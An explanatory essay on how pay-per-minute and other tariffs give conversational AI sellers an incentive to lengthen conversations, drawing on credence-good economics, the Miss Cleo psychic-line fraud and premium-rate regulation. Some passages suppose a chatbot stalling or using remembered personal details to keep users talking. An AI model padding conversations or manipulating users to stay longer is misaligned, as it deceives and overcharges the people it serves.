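# Pay-per-minute pricing and the incentives it creates for conversational AI

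## How conversational AI is sold, and when a longer conversation pays

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in text or speech using a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies. Businesses use it to take restaurant bookings and handle complaints, and individuals use it as a tutor, adviser or companion. Suppliers charge for it in several ways, including pay-per-minute pricing, which bases the bill directly on how long the conversation lasts. A seller who charges by the minute earns more from a slow answer than from a quick one, provided the customer stays on the line. Under a monthly fee, the same slow answer adds to the seller's costs but brings in no extra revenue that day. Economists have studied similar incentives for decades, mostly among doctors, car mechanics and taxi drivers, and much, but not all, of what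 they found also applies to chatbots.

### Who pays whom

The developer trains a language model and sells access to it. The deployer builds a chat or voice product on the model and decides how the product behaves. The payer receives the bill, and the user talks to the product. One party can fill several of these roles. A person who subscribes to a companion chatbot is both payer and user. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, is both developer and deployer, because it runs its support chatbot Fin on its own model, as VentureBeat reported in 2026.

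In the case of Yelp Host, a product that answers the phone for restaurants, different parties fill the four roles. Yelp, the review company, is the deployer. The developer is OpenAI, which in September 2026 began selling other companies a voice model named GPT-Live-1 for $0.05 a minute. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) quotes Yelp's technology chief on using it for reservations and food orders. When somebody calls to book a table, OpenAI bills Yelp for the length of the call, Yelp bills the restaurant (by the month, with an extra charge for calls beyond an allowance), and the caller pays neither. OpenAI charges by the second until the software closes the session. According to OpenAI's guide to voice costs, that includes silence and the time the caller spends waiting while the software looks something up. The models that do the looking up are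 billed separately.

PPC Land (2026) reported that by July 2026 Yelp Host had taken more than a million calls, which Yelp put at nearly two years of continuous talk. That is about a minute a call. At OpenAI's price, a one-minute call would cost Yelp five cents for the voice. If the call ran to two minutes, OpenAI would collect another five cents, less its computing costs. Yelp would bear that extra charge, since the restaurant's bill does not depend on minutes, and the caller would lose a minute. Whether an AI company gains from longer conversations therefore depends on which company it is and what it charges for.

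### Five tariffs

A tariff is the rule for calculating a bill from use. A per-minute tariff charges for time, as OpenAI's does for GPT-Live-1. A per-token tariff charges for text, counted in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. Sellers usually quote prices per million tokens. OpenAI's September 2026 rate card listed its GPT-6 Astra model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

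A subscription charges a flat sum for a period. ChatGPT Go, a low-cost version of OpenAI's chatbot, costs $8 a month (OpenAI, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). With advertising, advertisers pay, and the user pays less or nothing. Advertisers on ChatGPT pay either each time an ad appears or each time somebody makes a valid click on it, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers. Outcome-based pricing charges only when a defined result occurs. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 when its AI agent Fin resolves a customer's problem, and at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*).

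Companies combine these pricing methods. A deployer that uses GPT-Live-1 pays by the minute for the voice and usually by the token for the model behind it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for large firms and usage-billed access for other software companies as parts of one business. The same firm can therefore make money from a long conversation in one product and lose money on one in another, and both products may use the same model.

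### The length incentive

The length incentive is the change in a seller's profit, now and later, when a conversation runs a little longer. To write it down, let T be the length of the conversation in minutes. The conversation brings in revenue R(T), costs C(T) to supply, and changes the revenue that the seller can expect from this user in future by V(T). What the seller makes from it, all told, is

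R(T) − C(T) + V(T),

and the length incentive is the rate at which that sum grows with T:

R′(T) − C′(T) + V′(T).

The prime marks a rate of change, so R′(T) is the extra revenue per minute once the conversation has lasted T minutes. The seller gains from continuing the conversation if the total is positive and loses from it if the total is negative. Some tariffs add revenue in jumps, such as a fee for a solved problem, and for those we compare the profit at two conversation lengths instead of using a rate.

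R′ depends on the tariff. Under a per-minute tariff it is the price per minute, and under a subscription it is zero. Under per-token pricing it depends on how many tokens the next minute uses, and that number tends to rise because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model processes 120 tokens before its first reply and 174 before its second, although the user's second remark was barely longer than the first. Discounts for text the model has already processed reduce this effect. Under advertising, R′ is the chance that the next minute brings another paid view or click, times the price of that view or click. Under an outcome fee, it is the fee times the increase in the chance of success, which is positive while the problem is unsolved and zero once the chatbot has solved it.

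C′ is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more minute. In OpenAI's illustration, a 90-second voice session costs the deployer $0.075 for the voice and $0.02 for the work behind it, or a little over six cents a minute. R and C must refer to the same party, because the six cents are a cost to the deployer but revenue to the developer.

V′ is harder to estimate, because no rate card lists it and it can be positive or negative. A longer conversation may build a habit or an attachment, so that the user returns more often or keeps a subscription. It may equally annoy a user who only wanted a phone number, and who then trusts the chatbot less or tries a rival. The effect depends largely on what the user wants. Someone booking a table gains nothing from an extra minute, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot in the evening may want a longer conversation.

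The companies' own statements bear on V, though the companies are not neutral sources. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, explains in *Claude is a space to think* why it keeps ads out of Claude. It argues that ads would create an incentive to optimise for how much time people spend and how often they return, even though the most useful exchange might be a short one. It also says that its revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts. But subscriptions depend on people coming back too, so the argument also applies to them. When OpenAI announced its ads, it wrote "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promised to put users' trust before revenue. Even a purely selfish company could sincerely say the same if it believed that padding conversations would lose it more in trust than it would earn in ads.

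The closest published formula to this one is in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), which studies companies that sell model output by the token. The paper defines the provider's gain as revenue minus the cost of generating the output, and assumes both are proportional to the number of tokens. It is mainly about providers that misreport the count. For an honest provider, though, the formula reduces to a fixed margin per token, so a longer output always earns more if the price is above cost. The formula has no term for the future. When V is included, a longer conversation can lose money even at a healthy margin.

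### One question under five tariffs

In this example, a voice chatbot takes 15 minutes to answer a question it could have answered in 10. Each minute is assumed to cost the seller $0.10, somewhat more than in OpenAI's illustration, so the extra five minutes cost $0.50 under any tariff. The prices in the table are also assumptions. The token figure is based on 3,000 written tokens per minute, including those the model uses for reasoning before it speaks but not those it reads. That comes to $0.15 at GPT-6 Astra's listed price. The advertising figure assumes that the extra five minutes bring one more ad view, at $25 per thousand views, the level to which ChatGPT's ad prices had fallen in spring 2026, according to PPC Land.

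| Tariff | Assumed price | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Gain or loss, leaving V aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | $1.99 a minute | $9.95 | $0.50 | +$9.45 |
| Token | $0.15 of tokens a minute | $0.75 | $0.50 | +$0.25 |
| Subscription | $10 a month | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Advertising | $0.025 per ad view | $0.025 | $0.50 | −$0.475 |
| Outcome | $1 per resolution | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

The per-minute result is so much larger than the others because the assumed price is about twenty times the cost, not simply because the seller charges by the minute. At $0.12 a minute, the same stretch would earn ten cents, and a seller charging at cost would gain nothing from it.

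Stretching a call earns this seller an extra $9.45, half the $18.90 from an ordinary ten-minute call. If the user might call once more, stretching still pays unless it cuts the chance of that second call by more than 50 percentage points. With regulars who would otherwise each make ten more calls, worth $189 together, it loses revenue overall if it drives away more than 5 percent of them. The seller therefore has the strongest incentive to stretch calls with people who were unlikely to come back anyway.

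Under the subscription, the longer conversation costs the seller $0.50, so it must raise the chance of renewal by at least 5 percentage points to break even, since 5 percent of $10 is $0.50. This rough estimate counts only one month's fee and leaves out the cost of serving the user during that month. If serving the user costs $4, the seller needs a little over 8 points. If a user who renews once tends to stay for five months, 1 point is enough, again before the cost of service. An outsider who sees only the $10 price cannot tell which threshold applies to a given seller.

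At these costs, advertising looks much like the subscription, and the assumption of one extra ad in five minutes was generous, since fewer than 20 percent of ChatGPT's users saw an ad on any given day when PPC Land wrote. Clicks can change the result. OpenAI recommends starting bids of $3 to $5 a click, and *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports prices from $3 to $22. At $5 a click, the extra five minutes break even if they make a click 10 percentage points more likely, which seems a large effect for so short a conversation. By August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and the service had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar per user per year, enough to pay for ten minutes of talk at the assumed cost.

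Much of this depends on the ten-cent cost, and typed conversation can cost far less. At the listed price of GPT-6 Sol, a less expensive OpenAI model, a thousand written tokens (some 750 words) cost one cent. If the five extra minutes were typed and cost only that, the single ad view would leave a profit of 1.5 cents, and the subscriber would have to become only 0.1 percentage points more likely to renew to cover the cost. The immediate loss would then hardly matter to a subscription seller, and whether the seller had an incentive to lengthen or shorten conversations would depend almost entirely on V, the only quantity here that nobody can look up.

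The outcome figure assumes that the chatbot solves the problem either way. If the problem is still unsolved at minute ten, another minute that costs the seller $0.10 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of earning the $1 by at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise, the seller is better off giving up, which the customer may not want.

### Why the payer may not notice

A payer who could recognise padding would refuse to pay for it or go elsewhere. Recognising it is difficult in two ways, and economists have a name for each.

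Moral hazard arises when one party can profit from actions the other cannot observe. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) presents a mathematical model in which a principal hires an agent. The result depends on both the agent's effort and chance, so the principal cannot infer the effort from the result, and payment can depend only on what both can observe. In the paper's numerical example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run. Under the best contract based on running time alone, he makes only half the effort that the two would agree on if the principal could observe it.

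Somebody who pays a chatbot company by the minute can see how long a conversation lasts, but not whether the deployer told the chatbot to ask three questions where one would do. The risk is too much talk, whereas with the repairman it is too little effort. Artola Velasco and colleagues also note that in the textbook case the principal designs the contract to discipline the agent, whereas AI companies set their own prices and leave customers with little leverage. Holmstrom's more hopeful result is that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. A record of how long similar questions usually take would provide such information.

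Even a payer who could watch everything, including the instructions, might not know how much talk the problem required. A service is a credence good if the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, how much of it was necessary. Economists trace the category to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast credence goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect before buying, and with wine, which they get to know by drinking it. Car repair is the usual example. The car runs again, but the owner can't tell whether it needed a new part or a small adjustment.

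Some evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of their customers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is only suggestive, since doctors' families may be healthier to begin with. The paper also cites research in which caesarean births were more common the more they paid relative to ordinary deliveries.

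Only some conversations with a chatbot are credence goods. A caller booking a restaurant table knows quite well how long that should take. But someone who asks for advice about a lease, a rash or a marriage can't tell how long the answer needs to be, and may be glad of a long one that was no better than a short one.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also discuss taxis, where a passenger new to the city cannot tell whether the driver is taking the shortest route. But most taxi fares have a fixed part, which the driver collects once per passenger, so a driver who wastes time on a detour gives up the fixed part of the next fare. In the formula, the driver's C′ includes what the driver loses by delaying the next customer. A chatbot, by contrast, can hold thousands of conversations at once, and if the company has spare computing capacity, a long one does not keep the next customer waiting. A fixed charge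 per conversation will therefore discourage padding much less in a chatbot than in a taxi, unless it replaces part of the price per minute.

### Overcharging, engagement and intent

Complaints about chatbot pricing tend to confuse the incentive to prolong conversations with other problems, such as overcharging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish overcharging, which is billing for a service the customer never received, from overtreatment, which is supplying a service the customer did not need. A seller who bills 15 minutes for a 10-minute call is overcharging, while one who talks for 15 minutes when 10 would have been enough is overtreating, even though the bill is accurate.

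Billing for work that wasn't done and doing unnecessary work also respond to different remedies. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a dishonest garage. If the customer cannot see what the garage did and pays only if the car works, the garage earns most by doing the small repair and billing for the large one, since doing the large repair would cost more and bring in no more. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, that fraud fails, and the garage might do the large repair unnecessarily instead. Customers can check minutes with a clock, just as they can check replaced parts, whereas tokens are much harder for them to count. A per-minute seller who wants to earn more than the job is worth therefore has to provide the extra conversation.

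Engagement is measured use, in minutes, messages or return visits, and it can be high even when it loses the seller money. At the assumed costs, a subscriber who pays $10 and talks for more than 100 minutes in a month costs more to serve than the fee brings in. Engagement can also be high because the product is good. Speak, a language-learning company, found in early tests that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think before the tutor replied, and cut interruptions by almost 80 percent compared with earlier systems. OpenAI charges for those pauses, so it earns more if they lengthen the lesson, but they also seem to be what the learner needed.

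A length incentive follows from a tariff, a cost and the likely behaviour of customers, so finding one does not show that anyone set out to exploit it. OpenAI sells GPT-Live-1 by the minute, yet in its guide it advises deployers to get the user's task done with less unnecessary conversation and waiting. It calculates a saving of $0.05 for each minute that a faster model behind the voice takes off the call. Conversely, a chatbot may ramble even when every extra word costs its developer money, because the developer trained it on the preferences of people who liked long answers.

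### When the incentive changes behaviour

An incentive to lengthen conversations only has an effect if the seller can influence their length. Deployers can do so quite directly. With GPT-Live-1, they can set a voice agent's tone, pace and style in written instructions. A deployer can also decide how many questions the agent asks before it answers and what it does when the user tries to leave. The developer has a less direct influence, through training. In the Yelp case, OpenAI gains from a longer call, but Yelp writes the instructions and pays for the extra minute, which protects the caller quite well. The caller has no such protection when the company that charges by the minute also writes the instructions, and is even more exposed when that company also trains the model.

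A longer conversation pays only if the buyer also finds it hard to tell that it ran long. A person who calls an advice service once has no other calls to compare, but a firm that handles thousands a month can compare average lengths, try a second supplier on half of them, and calculate what each solved problem costs. OpenAI's guide recommends comparing the cost per successful task. Such comparisons may well explain why OpenAI advises brevity, since a developer whose voice model ran up its customers' bills would lose them to a rival with a quicker one.

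Lastly, competition and reputation must fail to punish the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can discipline sellers of credence goods by itself under three conditions. Customers must be alike. Getting the diagnosis from one seller and the treatment from another must be costly enough that the customer stays with the first. And either the customer can verify which service the seller supplied, or the seller is liable for supplying too little. Sellers then have reason to post prices that leave nothing to gain from cheating. A seller who makes the same profit on the short service as on the long one, for example, may as well supply the right one.

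A conversation with a chatbot meets the second condition fairly well, since the question and the answer happen in the same place, and under a per-minute tariff the customer can at least verify the length. It meets the first condition badly, because users differ enormously in how much explanation they need, and some need a long answer that others would consider padded. This makes it easier for a seller to justify padding, and hard even for an honest seller to say what the right length would have been.

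It is not clear how much reputation and competition help in practice. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had people play buyers and sellers of a credence good in a laboratory. Making sellers liable for inadequate service improved results a great deal. Letting sellers build a reputation did little, and competition lowered prices but didn't make sellers much more likely to supply the right service unless they were also liable. The liability finding does not transfer directly to per-minute chatbots, because that kind of liability guards against too little service and padding is too much. The findings that reputation and competition did little to improve service may still apply.

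## What premium-rate phone lines showed about selling talk by the minute

Companies sold conversation by the minute long before software could provide it. Callers to a premium-rate number pay more than the cost of the call, and whoever answers gets a share of the money. In the United States these numbers began with 900, and people called them for weather forecasts, legal advice, horoscopes, phone sex and companionship. The sellers had much the same incentive to prolong conversations as a chatbot company that charges by the minute. Some of them prolonged calls so freely that regulators recorded their methods in detail.

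### How a 900 call made money

The company behind a 900 line set the price. A telephone company carried the call, added the charge to the caller's monthly phone bill, kept a share and passed on the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Calling Up a New Range of Telephone Uses* dates the boom to 1987, when the long-distance carrier AT&T announced it would collect the fees this way. For a line that combined recordings with callers' responses, AT&T took 30 cents for the first minute, 25 cents for each further minute and about 10 percent for billing.

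On a $2-a-minute line, AT&T earned about 45 cents from each extra minute and the line's sponsor kept about $1.55. Nearly all of the $1.55 was profit if the line played a recording, since a recording costs almost nothing to keep playing. If a person did the talking, the sponsor had to pay that person from the $1.55.

Other firms often stood between the sponsor and the caller. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, describes "service bureaus" that set up lines for sponsors, and local phone companies that printed the charges on customers' bills. Whoever held the phone line got the bill, even if someone else had made the call. In Marketplace's *Why don't we use 900 numbers anymore* (2021), the analyst Roger Entner describes children who ran up hundreds of dollars on their parents' bills. In Connecticut, three young women called the Psychic Friends Network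 more than a dozen times from a friend's house. The bill came to $3,000, and the friend went to the police.

That story comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Telephone Psychics See Money in Their Futures*, which also reports that psychic lines were taking in about $300 million a year in 1997, a third of the 900 market. They charged up to $3.99 a minute and the average call brought in $40, so it lasted at least ten minutes. The market had already shrunk from its peak in 1992, when callers spent $3 billion on 900 numbers, according to New York Times figures that Marketplace cites.

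Recorded information was much cheaper than live advice. A weather line cost 75 cents a minute, while the Los Angeles Times' *900 Numbers* listed a legal-advice line at $3. One line for personal ads and group chat charged only 67 cents but had a 15-minute minimum, so every call cost at least ten dollars. Wages explain part of the difference in price. But a caller also knows when a weather forecast is over, while a psychic can always prolong a reading by turning another card. Even a believer can't judge the quality of a reading afterward, which makes it a credence good.

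### The Miss Cleo lines

The fullest account of how operators lengthened calls comes from a case brought in February 2002 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. It sued two Florida companies, Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network, and two of their officers. The companies' television advertisements starred a tarot reader known as Miss Cleo. The details below are allegations from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002). The companies settled before trial, and the FTC noted that a complaint is not a finding that the defendants broke the law.

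The advertisements offered a free reading on a toll-free number. Callers heard a recording or an operator give them a 900 number to dial instead. The first three minutes on that number were typically free, and each additional minute cost $4.99. In the companies' longer advertisements, Miss Cleo usually answered a caller's question in less than three or four minutes and then ended the call. A real call of that length would have earned the companies five dollars at most.

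Calls went to "psychic readers", contract workers who often worked from home and usually earned their pay by the minute. The companies tracked each reader's "call average", the average length of the reader's calls in minutes. Their routing system sent incoming calls first to the readers with the highest averages. Readers with lower averages got fewer calls and sometimes a lower rate of pay, and those who fell below a minimum, often 12 or 15 minutes, could lose the work. The companies could not listen to every call, but they wanted long calls and could measure length, so, like the principal in Holmstrom's model, they could base pay on what they measured.

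Readers began by asking for the caller's name, birth date, postal address and email address. They read the answers back slowly and asked the caller to confirm the spelling. This often used up all the free minutes before the reading started, and the companies also paid readers a bonus for every new address they collected. Readers then followed scripts or written guidelines that made the reading longer. They gave vague answers and left it to the caller to end the conversation.

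Some also lied about the price, telling callers that their free minutes had not run out or that time on hold cost nothing. They told callers already on hold that they would have to pay for the wait if they hung up but would get a credit if they stayed. The companies usually cut calls off after 60 minutes, by which time a call could have cost up to $300.

The free minutes gave the companies another reason to prefer one long call to two short ones. If every call began with three free minutes, a 15-minute call contained 12 paid minutes, worth $59.88, while two 7.5-minute calls contained only nine, worth $44.91. The fixed charge in a taxi fare has the opposite effect, because two short trips bring it in twice.

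Customers paid an average of $60 for the supposedly free calls, according to a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times (2002). That charge covers 12 minutes, and the free minutes bring the total to 15, the higher of the two common targets. This is what we would expect if the targets worked, though the match may be partly luck.

A caller who felt cheated would presumably not ring again, and the loss of that future revenue (the V in the formula) should have restrained the companies. But they had other ways of bringing people back. They sent letters in which a psychic claimed to have urgent news, often to addresses that readers had collected, and they telephoned some people several times a day.

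ConsumerAffairs' *Miss Cleo Settles for $500 Million* reports that the companies billed $1 billion in three years and collected about half. Even at that rate, a billed minute brought in about $2.50 before the phone company and the psychic reader took their shares. Under the settlement, which the FTC announced in November 2002, the companies gave up all pay-per-call business, forgave an estimated $500 million in unpaid charges and paid $5 million. That payment was about 1 percent of what they had collected, and they probably would never have recovered many of the forgiven charges. The month before, the companies and two officers had pleaded guilty to unlawful merchandising in Missouri, where they had to cancel about $18.8 million in bills, according to Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*.

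The complaint contains six counts, and none of them concerns the length of the readings. The FTC charged the companies with promising free readings that were not free, misstating the cost of staying on the line, demanding money that people did not owe, pestering them with calls, advertising without properly stating the price and threatening their credit records during disputes. If the readers had talked just as slowly but told the truth about the cost, it is not obvious which law they would have broken. Not every caller would have objected, either. ConsumerAffairs notes that many customers were satisfied, and court records don't include people who enjoyed a long reading.

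### The law that was already in force

The Miss Cleo lines grew under rules meant to prevent such practices. Congress had passed the *Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (1992) after finding that some 900-number businesses misled and harmed consumers. The FTC implemented the act through its 900-Number Rule, which took effect on November 1, 1993. The FTC's guide for businesses explains what sellers had to do at each stage.

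Advertisements for premium-rate phone lines had to state the price per minute. If the seller knew the length of the call in advance, the advertisement also had to state the total, so an advertisement for a ten-minute recording at $2.95 a minute had to give the total of $29.50. Advertisements for live conversations were exempt from stating a total because nobody knew how long the calls would last. Callers to a live line therefore learned the price per minute but not how many minutes they would need, which the operator could influence.

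The call had to open with a free preamble that named the company, described the service and repeated the price. A tone followed, and anyone who hung up within three seconds of it paid nothing. Sellers could therefore no longer make easy money by drawing out the introduction, though the FTC still required them to read the disclosures slowly enough for people to follow. Charging had to stop when the caller hung up, although sellers could still bill part of a minute as a whole one.

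Phone bills had to list 900-number calls separately from ordinary ones, with the date, the time and, for calls charged by time, the length. The customer then had 60 days to report an error. Whoever sent the bill had to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Until then, nobody could collect the disputed amount or report the customer to a credit agency. Errors included calls that the customer never made, calls shorter than the bill stated and services that the seller had misrepresented, but not dissatisfaction with the quality of the service. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms, the procedure protected customers against overcharging but not against overtreatment, so a caller had no grounds to dispute 15 minutes of padding if the bill recorded the length accurately.

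Other measures protected the person who paid the bill from other people who used the phone. The FCC required local phone companies to offer to block all 900 numbers where technically feasible, and barred all phone companies from cutting off ordinary service over unpaid 900 calls. The FTC banned services aimed at children under 12, except genuinely educational ones, and required a warning that callers under 18 needed a parent's permission.

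Calls that could never cost more than $2 needed no preamble. A line that charged 50 cents a minute was exempt if it disconnected the caller after four minutes. The exemption gave sellers a small incentive to cap the length of their calls, but little incentive to the operator of a psychic line whose average call cost $40.

Most of these measures regulated what sellers said, whom they targeted, and how they billed and collected. Only a few limited the charges themselves. The preamble had to be free, charges had to stop when the call ended, and the seller could not bill more than the preamble had announced. After the tone, each additional minute still earned the seller as much as it had before the rules. Congress had also told the FTC to consider two measures that addressed the length of calls: disconnecting callers after one full cycle of a programme, and sounding a beep during live group calls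 so that people noticed the minutes passing. The FTC's guide mentions neither as a requirement.

### Where the sellers went

By most accounts the rule worked well on the lines it covered. The FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998), which proposed widening the rule, reports that phone companies, consumer groups and state officials had all seen complaints about 900 numbers fall sharply. Complaints about other numbers then took their place. In 1996 the National Consumers League, a consumer group, received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers, which are supposed to be free, as about 900 numbers.

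Sellers avoided the rule in two main ways. One was to use foreign telephone companies. The law covered only services that cost more than the transmission of the call, so an operator could use a number in a country with expensive international calls, charge nothing beyond the price of the call, and take a share of what the foreign company earned. In a 1997 case, the FTC alleged that Audiotex Connection and others had distributed a program that silently disconnected people's modems from their internet provider and dialled a number in Moldova. The connection stayed open, and the charges kept growing, until the user switched off the computer.

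The other route used an exemption for customers who had agreed to the terms beforehand. According to the FTC, some sellers invented such agreements when people called an 800 number and billed the phone line the call came from.

In 1998 the FTC proposed extending its rules to paid information and entertainment on any number. Four years later it still had not adopted the change, according to its *Supporting Statement of the Federal Trade Commission for the Information Collection Provisions*. Sellers said they had left 900 numbers because of high carrier fees and "chargebacks", in which phone companies credited customers who disputed a bill. They also said that callers paid less on the other numbers. Consumer groups and law-enforcement officials replied that those numbers were cheaper because customers there had no protection and could not get their money back. Both accounts may be true, and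 in either case the dispute rights had affected sellers' profits.

The 900 trade never recovered. In the Las Vegas Sun article *Psychic predicts another sucker will be calling*, an AT&T marketing manager said that business had tapered off as the rules removed confusion among consumers, which suggests that some of the earlier demand had depended on the confusion. The rules weren't the only cause, since the web by then offered much of the same material for free. The FTC's rule was still in force in 2015, but there was little left to apply it to. The agency's *Supporting Statement for Information Collection Provisions of the Trade Regulation Rule* (2015) reports that the number of allocated blocks of 900 numbers fell from 123 in 2010 to 60 in 2013, and that two national carriers had left the business.

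### Caps and cut-offs

A cap on the price of a call weakens the seller's incentive to prolong it more directly than a price message does. Some American carriers set such caps themselves. By 1991 the long-distance company Sprint limited the price of a 900 call to $15, according to Bankers' Hotline (1991), and Pacific Bell's limit in California was $20. At $3.99 a minute, a caller reaches $15 in under four minutes. After that the seller earns nothing more but still has to pay whoever is talking, so it does best to end the call. However, the seller can reach the cap sooner by charging more per minute, or persuade the caller to hang up and ring again. The Los Angeles Times expected prices to rise quickly to Pacific Bell's maximum.

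European governments wrote limits into law. The 2012 version of Germany's telecommunications act, since replaced, had separate sections on maximum prices, forced disconnection and waiting queues (BMWi, 2012). According to a research note for the German parliament, premium services could charge at most €3 a minute. Another parliamentary document gives the limit as €30 for services that charged by the call. A limit on the price per minute makes each extra minute less profitable, but at €3 a minute many sellers would still have gained from prolonging a call.

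In Austria, JUSLINE's *§ 122 KEM-V 2009* (2009), still in force in August 2026, requires the network operator to disconnect a premium call charged by time after 30 minutes at the latest, or after 60 minutes if it costs less than €2.20 a minute. The longest possible call therefore costs €131.40 at €2.19 a minute but only €66 at €2.20. A seller who relied on very long calls would earn more just below the threshold, and would have to charge about twice as much per minute to earn the same from half an hour. Within the limit, sellers have as strong an incentive as ever to prolong calls, so the cut-off mainly protects people from the largest bills. The Miss Cleo lines cut calls off after 60 minutes, which still allowed a $300 call.

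In Britain, Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024) announced that the communications regulator would take over regulation from a specialised body and replace the old code of practice with its own order. *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* (2024) covers price restrictions for some types of service, notifying users of charges during virtual chat, supplying a service within a reasonable time, and vulnerable consumers. Radio advertisements for services that normally last five minutes or more must also warn of a long call, according to Radiocentre's *Premium Rate & 0800 Phone Services*. Live and virtual chat are exempt, although a chat is much easier to prolong than a recording.

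### Paying to be on hold

Companies also used premium numbers for customer service, where callers were not looking to buy conversation. A customer whose insurer has made a mistake cannot take the problem to a rival, because only that insurer can correct it. If the insurer gets a share of the call revenue, it earns money for every minute the customer spends on hold, and it can save on staff by making callers wait longer.

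Firms earned modest sums from premium-rate lines. Insurance Post's *Premium rate phone ban to cost insurers £90,000 per year* reports an estimate by the technology firm Callstream that a ban could cost insurers up to £90,000 a year in lost revenue. If that is the figure for one firm, it might pay for about three call-centre workers. A post on Digital Podcast, a weak source, complained that half an hour on hold to an Irish 0818 number could cost €15, and that phone companies marketed such numbers to businesses as a way to earn money from calls. This revenue gave firms less reason to answer calls quickly, though it doesn't prove that any firm kept customers waiting on purpose.

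Europe dealt with this by removing the revenue from calls about existing contracts. Vonage's *What's in a Telephone Number* quotes the Europe-wide rule that a trader may charge no more than the basic telephone rate for these calls. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has applied the same limit to financial firms since October 26, 2015. The FCA allows ordinary, mobile and free numbers but rules out premium numbers and others that pass part of the call charge to the firm. Firms outside finance face a similar ban, and callers who were overcharged can claim back the excess, according to *Customer services call charges*, a British consumer guide. Many organisations use numbers beginning with 03, on which Ofcom forbids revenue sharing.

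This ban acts more directly on the tariff than any other measure in this history. It reduces R′, the revenue from another minute, to zero without anyone having to judge how long a call should have been. It does not guarantee short queues, since a firm still saves wages by answering slowly. Regulators could go this far because the customer was not buying talk. They left the 09 numbers alone, and Ofcom's *Future of telephone numbers* explains that sharing call revenue is how callers pay for services on those numbers. A ban there would have eliminated those services as well as the incentive to prolong calls.

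### What carries over to AI

The closest match to a psychic line would be a chatbot that charges individuals by the minute, at a price well above cost, for advice when nobody can say how long it should take. The Miss Cleo case suggests that announcing a clear per-minute price at the start gives such customers only limited protection. It also suggests that a company can encourage stalling without explicitly asking for it. Routing calls to the readers with the longest average calls was enough to favour those who stalled, and a deployer that kept whichever version of its chatbot held people longest would favour stalling in much the same way.

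Voice chatbots cost less to run than psychic lines, which had to pay a reader part of the revenue from every minute and needed a separate reader for each caller. A chatbot costs a few cents a minute and can talk to many callers at once, so at any given price an extra minute is more profitable. But low costs also allow competitors to charge a few cents a minute instead of $4.99, which would leave little to gain from prolonging conversations. How far prices fall depends on whether customers compare them, which few callers to psychic lines are likely to have done.

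A deployer of conversational AI also has more direct control over conversations than the psychic companies had. Those companies used pay, call routing and the threat of dismissal to get a national network of readers to follow their methods, and any reader could refuse or talk to an investigator. A deployer can change how every conversation runs by editing one set of instructions. But those instructions are a written record, so an investigator who obtains them does not have to reconstruct the policy from callers' complaints.

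Callers to 900 numbers also had to consent to each call. They dialled the number, heard the price and could then hang up without being charged. After a forced disconnection, they had to repeat these steps to call again. An AI service that stores a customer's card details can start the next conversation without any such step, unless the law or the deployer adds one.

Memory could make a chatbot's conversations shorter or longer. The readers spent the first minutes collecting names and birth dates, and the senders of some of the later letters falsely claimed personal knowledge of the caller. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can skip the questions and finish sooner, but it can also keep the user talking by mentioning last week's quarrel with a sister just as the user is about to say goodbye.

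Finally, the 900 prefix made premium-rate calls easy to recognise. A parent could block all 900 numbers with one request to the phone company, and carriers knew which calls to cap and which charges to list separately. Conversations with AI have no common prefix. People reach them through apps, websites and ordinary phone numbers, and they may pay by card or through an app store, or someone else may pay.

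## AI services that charge by the minute

AI companies rarely charge consumers by the minute. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) classified the prices that leading AI companies published in September 2026. The most common arrangement was a subscription with a usage quota, which 16 of 29 products had. Two services that charged by the minute, a virtual girlfriend and an AI Jesus, sold time with a particular character, much as the psychic lines did. Businesses, however, routinely pay by the minute for software that talks to their customers, which changes who gains from a long call.

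### CarynAI

In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, a 23-year-old with 1.8 million Snapchat followers, launched a voice chatbot that imitated her and was offered as a girlfriend for $1 a minute. The company Forever Voices built it from 2,000 hours of her videos and OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and ran it on the messaging app Telegram. *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology* (Sternlicht, 2023) reports that the chatbot brought in $71,610 in its first week of testing. About 1,000 people had used it, so they paid for an average of roughly 72 minutes each.

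Use varied widely around that average, with some people talking for ten minutes a day and others for several hours. Twenty people who talked for three hours a day would have paid $25,200 that week, more than a third of the total. Sternlicht asked what Forever Voices would do about overuse. The company had no firm plan, but its chief executive, John Meyer, said that when a user reached two hours a day, it "might" start training the chatbot "in very subtle ways" to slow down a little.

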